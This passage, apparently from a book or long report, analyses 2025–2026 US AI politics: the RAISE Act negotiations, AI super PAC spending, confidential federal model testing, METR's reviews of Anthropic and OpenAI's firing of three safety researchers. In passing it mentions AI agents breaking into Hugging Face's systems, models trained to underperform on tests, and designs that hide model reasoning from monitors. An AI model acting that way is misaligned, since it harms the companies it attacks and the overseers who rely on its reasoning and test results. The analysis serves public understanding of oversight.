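New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, three months before California's legislature approved SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. Like SB 1047, it required developers to write a safety plan and keep records detailed enough for their tests to be repeated. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting on its own. They had 72 hours to report an incident that showed an increased risk of such harm, including the theft of a model. The sponsors, Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, had already dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from their first version,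 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

A governor of New York can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and can offer to sign it if legislators promise to pass a second bill that changes the first. The public does not see these negotiations. The RAISE Act's opponents, who had lost in the legislature, therefore had six months to lobby Governor Kathy Hochul. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) names two of them, the trade group NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports. The network sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill. Ron Conway, the investor whom supporters of SB 1047 had suspected of influencing its veto, helped raise money for Hochul's reelection. Bores also helped raise money for her, at an event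 that brought in nearly $250,000.

On December 9 Hochul proposed to cross out the whole bill and replace it with the text of California's SB 53. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quotes a person who had read the proposal and described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." The sponsors did win some things back before Hochul signed on December 19:

| | Passed in June | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
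|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the proposal |
| Small models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
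| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, on evidence of increased risk | Within 15 days, mostly after harm | Within 72 hours, mostly after harm |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors also won a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office is funded by developers and can write further rules. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports a smaller gain, a wording change that requires developers to explain how they "handle" risks instead of how they "approach" them. Hochul signed the amending bill on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

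The change to incident reporting may be the most important, because companies still have 72 hours to report but that period often starts later. Under the June bill, a company whose model was stolen would have had to report the theft if it raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under the final law, it generally has to do so only once someone has died or been injured, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

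The evidence on who asked for these changes is less clear. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that venture capitalists had applied "a lot of pressure" and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, writes that Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had wanted the bill to look more like California's. But Lapowsky's sources said the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording in negotiations, so Hochul may have moved the bill closer to California's law than the local industry wanted. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Hochul had a good reason to match California, because President Trump was about to sign an order against state AI laws, and it would be harder to call those laws a patchwork if two large states had nearly the same rules.

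Bores drew a different conclusion. In the week of Hochul's proposal, a super PAC released its first advertisement against him, more than six months before his primary. Bores called it "a message to the governor", according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. One of Lapowsky's sources also guessed that the super PAC had scared Hochul, whose spokesperson replied that donations had no effect on her decisions. This evidence is thin, since it consists of an anonymous guess and the view of the ad's target. The bill's opponents did best in the narrowest setting. They lost in the legislature, where 73 of 79 letters had supported the bill, but won most of what they wanted in private talks with the governor's office.

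### Two networks of super PACs

The advertisement came from Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. The network wanted Congress to replace state laws with one light national standard. It works through an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

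Josh Vlasto, one of the leaders of Leading the Future, had advised Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024 against politicians who favored strict rules for that industry, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Soon afterward, Congress passed major legislation the industry wanted. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* describes Leading the Future as an attempt to repeat this success.

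Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded the rival network, Public First, with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The network wanted stricter federal rules and opposed overriding state laws unless such rules were in place. Its central organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. It is tied to three super PACs, of which Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third is bipartisan. By July the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

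Published figures for Leading the Future vary more widely. NDTV Profit reports that the group announced $140 million in commitments, while The Texas Tribune found that it had raised just over $50 million by the end of 2025. The larger figure apparently includes pledges.

Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its gifts on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit nevertheless passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC that spent heavily for Bores. That money could have come from other donors, so the transfer does not show that anyone broke the condition. But a restricted gift that pays for a group's research or lobbying frees more of its other money for campaigns, so the condition probably made less difference than it seems to.

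### Advertisements that leave out AI

Most of the networks' advertisements did not mention AI. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Republican lawyer Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment and defeating China. An advertisement for another Texas Republican, Jessica Steinmann, promised "American innovation", support for the police and a lower cost of living. Both candidates won their nominations.

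Public First used the same approach. The Texas Tribune reports that most advertisements from AI super PACs in both camps did not mention AI, although its named examples all come from American Mission. The names of Public First's committees, "Defending Our Values" and "Jobs and Democracy", did not mention AI either, so voters who saw the advertisements could not have worked out what the group wanted. Defending Our Values spent about $234,000 for Alex Mealer, a Republican in the Houston area who did not fully agree with Public First. She told the Tribune she wanted to help write President Trump's AI framework into law, but Public First opposes the framework's plan to override state laws.

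In Schattschneider's theory, bystanders choose a side according to what they think the fight is about. These advertisements drew voters into a fight over AI while telling them it was about something else. The voters decided who won the seat, but the debate over AI rules did not widen. The theory does not anticipate this kind of issue containment in a public arena.

A group may avoid talking about AI because its position is unpopular. An NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so Leading the Future had little to gain from raising the subject. That cannot explain Public First, which had public opinion on its side. Carson put its support at 85% of the public, and Kollman would expect a group that popular to advertise its cause. A better explanation is that few people based their vote on AI. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm,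 asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI had risen in importance more than any other but still ranked only 29th (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). A group that wants to win a Republican primary in Texas will therefore do better by campaigning on Trump than on AI.

The AI message was aimed at other politicians, who know who pays for such advertisements. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks were partly "sending a signal". Leading the Future warned that it would attack politicians who regulated AI without the industry's input, and Public First promised to defend those politicians.

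### The Democratic primary in Manhattan

The race in New York's 12th congressional district was different because both sides talked openly about AI. The district covers the middle of Manhattan, and its longtime representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Bores, a computer engineer who had worked for the data company Palantir, entered the Democratic primary in October 2025. Leading the Future claimed in its first advertisement against him that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation. An advertisement supporting him praised the same law for holding "big tech accountable", ArcaMax reported.

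On June 23 another state assemblyman, Micah Lasher, won with 39% of the vote. Bores had 35%, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 11%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Lasher told the AI companies in his victory speech that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

Published totals for the money spent on Bores's side run from $13 million to $19 million, mostly because reporters counted different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives $13 million for Public First alone. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives $21.3 million for Public First and Leading the Future together, of which Leading the Future spent $8.1 million and Public First $13.2 million. Stan and NDTV Profit both put Public First at $15 million. They may have included the $1.7 million from Dream NYC, a separate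 super PAC, which would bring the total to $14.9 million. Most of Dream NYC's money came from two people who work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded another group.

| Group | Spent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | $8.1 million | Against Bores |
| Public First's super PACs | About $13.2 million | For Bores |
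| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen) | $3.3 million | For Bores |
| Dream NYC | $1.7 million | For Bores |
| Super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg | $10 million | For Lasher |

Bores's supporters thus spent about $18.2 million, close to the $18 million in City & State and the $19 million in Rogelberg. AI money totals about $26 million, compared with Rogelberg's $27 million. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report from NPR, gives more than $29 million for a wider set of AI and technology groups, around $3 million more than this list accounts for.

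### Whether money beat Bores

Bores blamed his defeat partly on money, saying that "a handful of oligarchs" had spent over $10 million to make an example of the race. But the AI groups that supported him spent more than twice as much as the one that attacked him. Including money from Bloomberg, a former mayor for whom Lasher had once worked, spending against Bores or for Lasher came to $18.1 million, almost exactly what Bores's side spent. Bloomberg's support appears to have been unrelated to AI.

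Lasher also had advantages that money could not easily buy. He had worked for Nadler, who endorsed him, and had been Hochul's policy director. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports that he drew on his ties to the Jewish community in the most heavily Jewish district in the country, although the leading candidates mostly agreed about Israel. Rogelberg writes that Lasher was expected to win.

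The $8 million of attacks could have decided a race with a four-point margin, but without them much of the $18 million on the other side would probably not have come either. It seems unlikely that Bores would have done better if both networks had stayed away. He was seeking his first term in a field with a Kennedy and the incumbent's chosen successor, and would have had trouble getting noticed.

Leading the Future also got a poor return on the $8 million it spent, because Lasher, like Bores, supported the RAISE Act. Lasher had co-sponsored the law, supported a moratorium on building data centers and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. Responding to the outcome in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, the network's co-founder Vlasto said it would go on supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

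If money changed AI policy in New York, it most likely did so in December, when Hochul alone was choosing between two texts and was facing reelection. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effects of months of ordinary lobbying from those of a threatened advertising campaign.

### Whether the spending made AI more visible

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored California's two bills, argued that the attacks backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash carried him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Calvin was on Bores's side, but NPR's reporters also concluded that the advertisements had mainly raised Bores's profile.

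The polling is weaker evidence than it looks. Bores had entered the race only about two months before the first attack, and most new candidates start in single digits. The $18 million his supporters spent also contributed to his rise. But much of that spending was a response to the attacks, which supports the claim in another way.

The case is harder to make for the country as a whole. Outside New York, the networks mostly ran advertisements that did not mention AI, so these could not have made people think about it. Voters had other reasons to pay attention, including disputes over new data centers and, from July, reports of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers. News coverage of the money reached beyond Manhattan, and some candidates used it. Doug Fiefia, who had defied the White House over his AI bill in Utah, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate. But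 Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) describes many candidates trying to make outside money the main issue in their primaries, and several of them lost their seats.

The fight widened most clearly inside OpenAI. After the Bores race, so many employees objected to Brockman's donations that he backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said he would not give again. Technology workers financed a new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, to support regulation. Schattschneider warned that a wider fight may not go the way those who started it expect. His warning applies well here because the newcomers included the donors' own staff.

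### The general election

The networks spent much less openly in the general election. By late October they had put $50.7 million into the primaries, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of Leading the Future's other fall spending went to safe seats. The final share for contested races was probably somewhat higher, because super PACs linked to the network spent late in South Carolina.

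Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the companies had finally noticed how much people disliked AI. A simpler reason to prefer primaries is that few voters take part in them, candidates are often unknown, and the parties' own large super PACs usually stay out, so a million dollars has more effect. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports a similar explanation from Leading the Future, that primaries were a better place to build a candidate's name and shape their views on AI. The two reasons are compatible, but the second would have applied even if the industry had been popular.

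Each network's record on the whole midterm cycle, as NDTV Profit reported it, looks like this:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Elected to Congress | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

The spending figures add up to far more than the $79 million that Stan reports for all AI super PACs in House and Senate races. The networks' totals probably include state elections and other costs. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

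Leading the Future's better record mostly reflects its choice of candidates, since many ran in safe seats. In its largest effort in a competitive race, two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans whom the network had supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

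The AI industry's defeat was smaller than a widely cited result suggests. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won, so AI groups accounted for only a small part of the loss.

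### Separating the networks from the Democratic wave

The national swing to the Democrats makes it difficult to credit either network with any particular win. In close races, party predicted the results much better than the source of the money did. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in the Republican primary, but he then lost to a Democrat in a district that had been redrawn to favor Republicans. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat supported by Leading the Future, won. Republicans backed by either network mostly lost the closest races. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Public First supported, was one of the exceptions.

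A fair test would compare each candidate with others from the same party in similar districts. Simple counts of wins and losses make a network that chooses safe seats look more effective. The primaries are a little more informative because the national swing does not affect them. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters and one had lost, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. Bores was the only Public First candidate who had lost. But both networks favored incumbents and likely winners, so these records are also weak evidence. Little in this election suggests that money mattered more than Baumgartner and colleagues found it did in lobbying disputes.

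The same caution applies to two candidates who wrote state AI laws and won seats in the House. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won in California, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. Manny Rutinel, who helped write the 2024 Colorado act that the legislature has since replaced, unseated a Republican incumbent. Public First spent $600,000 against that incumbent, and Larsen's group had spent $977,000 on Rutinel in the primary. Rutinel had made AI regulation central to his campaign, which shows that a candidate could do so in a competitive district and win. It is unclear how much the issue helped him, because Democrats took seats from Republicans across the country that year.

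The winners do not fit neatly into the two camps either, and campaign money evidently did not commit them to their funders' views on AI. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Donalds, who won in Florida, supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

### What each side made of the result

Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Bores, who had lost his own race, said that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Exit polls partly supported them, as two-thirds of voters thought that AI would do society more harm than good. Both men also had reason to see a Democratic landslide as a verdict on AI.

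Leading the Future emphasized how many of its candidates had won and said it would spend again in 2028. It had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will be four seats short of that, so they will need Republican votes to pass most bills. The industry can therefore keep a law from passing without persuading a majority of Congress or of the public.

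## Confidential model testing and the staff who spoke out

Even without a new AI law from Congress, federal officials were already influencing in 2026 which models Americans could use, and they did so in private. Before a company releases a model, testers try to make it do dangerous things, such as break into a simulated computer network or help design a pathogen. Only the company and its testers see all the results. New Yorkers knew that Governor Hochul had a bill on her desk, but outsiders may not learn about a dispute over a model test unless an insider tells them.

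### From safety institute to standards center

During the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which it placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute could not order companies to act. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways to make the models safer.

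The tests were private, but the American and British institutes published some of the results. In late 2024 they released joint reports on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, covering the models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The Claude report came out about four weeks after the model, too late for anyone to object to the release. Outsiders could still examine and criticize the testers' methods.

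In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. As in Britain, much of the work continued under the new name. The center kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and gained the task of protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules. It could also still publish evaluations when it chose to, and that autumn it released an unflattering one of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

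### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

President Trump planned to sign a broader order on government access to new models on May 21, 2026, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). This fits Culpepper's account of influence, since the industry's allies needed only phone calls and no public campaign.

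Trump signed the narrower version, Executive Order 14409, in private on June 2. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm summary, describes a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, which officials would use to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government would choose together. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and NIST among the bodies with 60 days to design the system.

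The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. According to a legal critique in Just Security, this was hardly a concession, because the president could not lawfully have required licenses without authority from Congress.

On June 12, without waiting for the administration's own framework, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These controls restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, probably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality, and they returned on July 1.

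The legal basis was doubtful. Under the export regulations, revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. An essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that this rule is a strained fit for a chatbot, because the answers a foreigner might get from it do not exist yet, and the department has said that such potential access is not a release. Officials could in principle have put the models themselves on the control list, but the category that would have covered them was part of a Biden-era rule that the same department rescinded in May 2025. The weak legal theory was still enough, because a company that loses sales every day gains little from a lawsuit that may take months.

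Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe this should "become the long-term default" but called it the best way to reach wider release. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models are approved. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system the worst version of a licensing regime, but noted that Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

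Both companies were losing to the government in June, and Schattschneider would expect the losing side to draw the public into the dispute. But OpenAI protested only mildly and complied at once. It had a strong reason to keep the dispute small, because the officials it would have attacked also had the power to let it sell its product.

### How a security frame shortens the list

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Britain has a direct interest in the last question because its institute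 has tested American models since 2024. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The secrecy follows partly from the way officials describe the danger. If the danger is a biased or faulty product, customers and workers have a strong claim to the test results, which they can use to avoid the product, sue its maker or complain to a legislator. If the danger is a model that can break into a power company's network, the results could help an attacker, so only officials with security clearances, a few of the company's employees and the trusted partners are entitled to see them. Most staff at AI companies have no clearance, so even the engineers who built a model may not see the benchmark that determines whether it is covered.

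The order's wording gives the government's reasons for confidentiality. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes a clause making access "subject to appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk" and intellectual property protections. These concerns are good reasons to guard an unreleased model, which a thief could copy, and to hide the test questions, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on purpose.

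The reasons for keeping tests confidential are much weaker reasons for hiding the rules. The government could publish who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can appeal without revealing any tests. The European Union publishes its threshold for systemic risk and the powers of its AI Office, but keeps what companies tell the office confidential.

On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, said the government would likely use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". That threat makes it hard to call the framework voluntary. The institute adds that nobody has named the agency responsible or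 published a threshold for what counts as failing to cooperate, and fears that a president could punish a company for the political views in a model's output. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, also warns that officials who control a company's access to revenue can extract concessions.

Progressive and libertarian groups thus both objected to the secrecy. They could argue about the lack of published rules, but they had no text to criticize clause by clause. Opponents of the Great American AI Act had criticized its text that way in June, and they won changes within seven weeks.

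### What METR saw and the public did not

Companies also control what outside testers may publish. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests models for dangerous abilities. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

METR examined Anthropic under several arrangements in 2026. A pilot in February and March also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The next examination was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted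 this review but changed only minor wording. Finally, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

| Published | What METR used | What Anthropic withheld | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 20 | The internal version of Anthropic's August risk report | Nothing from the review | Risk from misalignment probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
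| November 5 | About 11 weeks of access to internal data, plus staff interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Models improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier |

Anthropic withheld more from publication when it had shown reviewers more. It could leave the October review unchanged because those reviewers had worked from one document. Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version had also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

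The November assessment was about 100 pages long before redactions. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR regretted that the public would have to rely on its judgment "more than we consider ideal", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when outside checking is most useful.

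Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap" and so worsen the risk that worried METR.

Outsiders cannot tell which deletions protected the world rather than Anthropic's lead. The safety argument for the deletions is serious, because if a few techniques explain why research is accelerating, a detailed account of those techniques would help everyone accelerate. But McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

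One gap between the public and private accounts did come out. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two and it thought exceeding two was "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, 1.5% short of two. The public wording was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

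The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. McCandlish had already promised a report on the subject, so METR may have affected only the timing.

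METR could also share some of what it learned with a larger audience. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR conduct a limited inquiry, and METR's report came out in late August. On September 30, METR published its president Chris Painter's written testimony to the US Senate on the incident. An evaluator with outside funding that works with several companies can survive losing one company's cooperation, but an employee who speaks out usually has more to lose.

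### The resignations of 2024 and the "right to warn"

Several people who worked on safety left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who together had led a team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, had left in April and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected this to cost him his shares, which he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. After the press revealed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former staff had already earned, and it released them from the promise not to criticize it.

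OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner that April over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

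The signers argued that companies held a great deal of information about the risks of their systems but had only weak duties to share it, so employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

They asked companies to adopt four principles:

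- No agreement should forbid criticism of a company over risk, and no company should punish it by taking away pay that someone has already earned.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
- Current and former staff should be able to raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

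The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed. A mistaken employee could reveal a valuable or dangerous secret in good faith. The signers limited the principle by accepting that staff should first use the company's anonymous process if it has an adequate one.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Two years later, OpenAI fired three researchers in a dispute over almost the same question. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

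The technical issue was whether people could still read how a model reaches its decisions. Current models write out intermediate steps in a scratchpad called the "chain of thought", and investigators had used these scratchpads to reconstruct what the agents did at Hugging Face. Korbak and Balesni had jointly led an influential 2025 paper on why developers should keep this reasoning readable. By the summer of 2026, some AI company workers were discussing efforts to build models that would reason longer and write down less, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

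Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen members. In August he helped write a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it. METR had meanwhile hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help it read the Hugging Face logs, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR.

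On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. The company's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI fired all three on October 1. A week later they published a letter to its board and safety committees.

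The two sides agree on little else:

| | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A pattern of mishandling sensitive information, against clear policies | Safety advocacy that conflicted with the company's interests |
| Contact with outsiders | Signal was not an approved channel, but was not the only reason | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and disappearing messages are good security |
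| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | The company gave this as the reason, though Wang had asked it to remove the access |
| Leaks | The three broke the rules on handling information | They never shared confidential information outside the company |

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a number of violations, which it did not connect to METR or Hugging Face. Korbak says a company official told him verbally, with nothing in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. Greenblatt denies that he was the source of the article.

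The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. An employer may have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, and the researchers' reputation for safety work does not show that they followed the rules on secrets. But OpenAI's explanation for Wang is hard to follow if the access was not the problem, and without specifics, other employees have to guess which conduct is forbidden. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations to keep outside auditors, preserve monitoring and support open discussion. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it.

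The dismissals failed to contain the dispute, and within days a design question that two dozen people had seen in a company channel reached national newspapers. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* brought the argument about monitoring to readers who had probably never heard of a chain of thought. The three researchers could speak more freely because they had already lost their jobs, but they were still careful not to reveal company secrets.

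### What the law protects and what speaking costs

Insiders can bring a dispute to a wider audience only if they know something that others do not and can withstand the consequences of disclosing it. Paul Berg's committee met both conditions in 1974, because its members understood the experiments better than anyone else and, as established academics, risked little by announcing their doubts. AI company staff usually have the knowledge, but their employers control their salaries, shares and access to the evidence.

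The law makes some kinds of report less risky. SB 53 protects safety staff at frontier developers who tell California's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Federal trade secrets law lets people disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. They protect people who go to the press only if earlier reports brought no proper action, the public faces imminent danger, or there is a real prospect of retaliation. It is unclear how much the European rules help an engineer in San Francisco.

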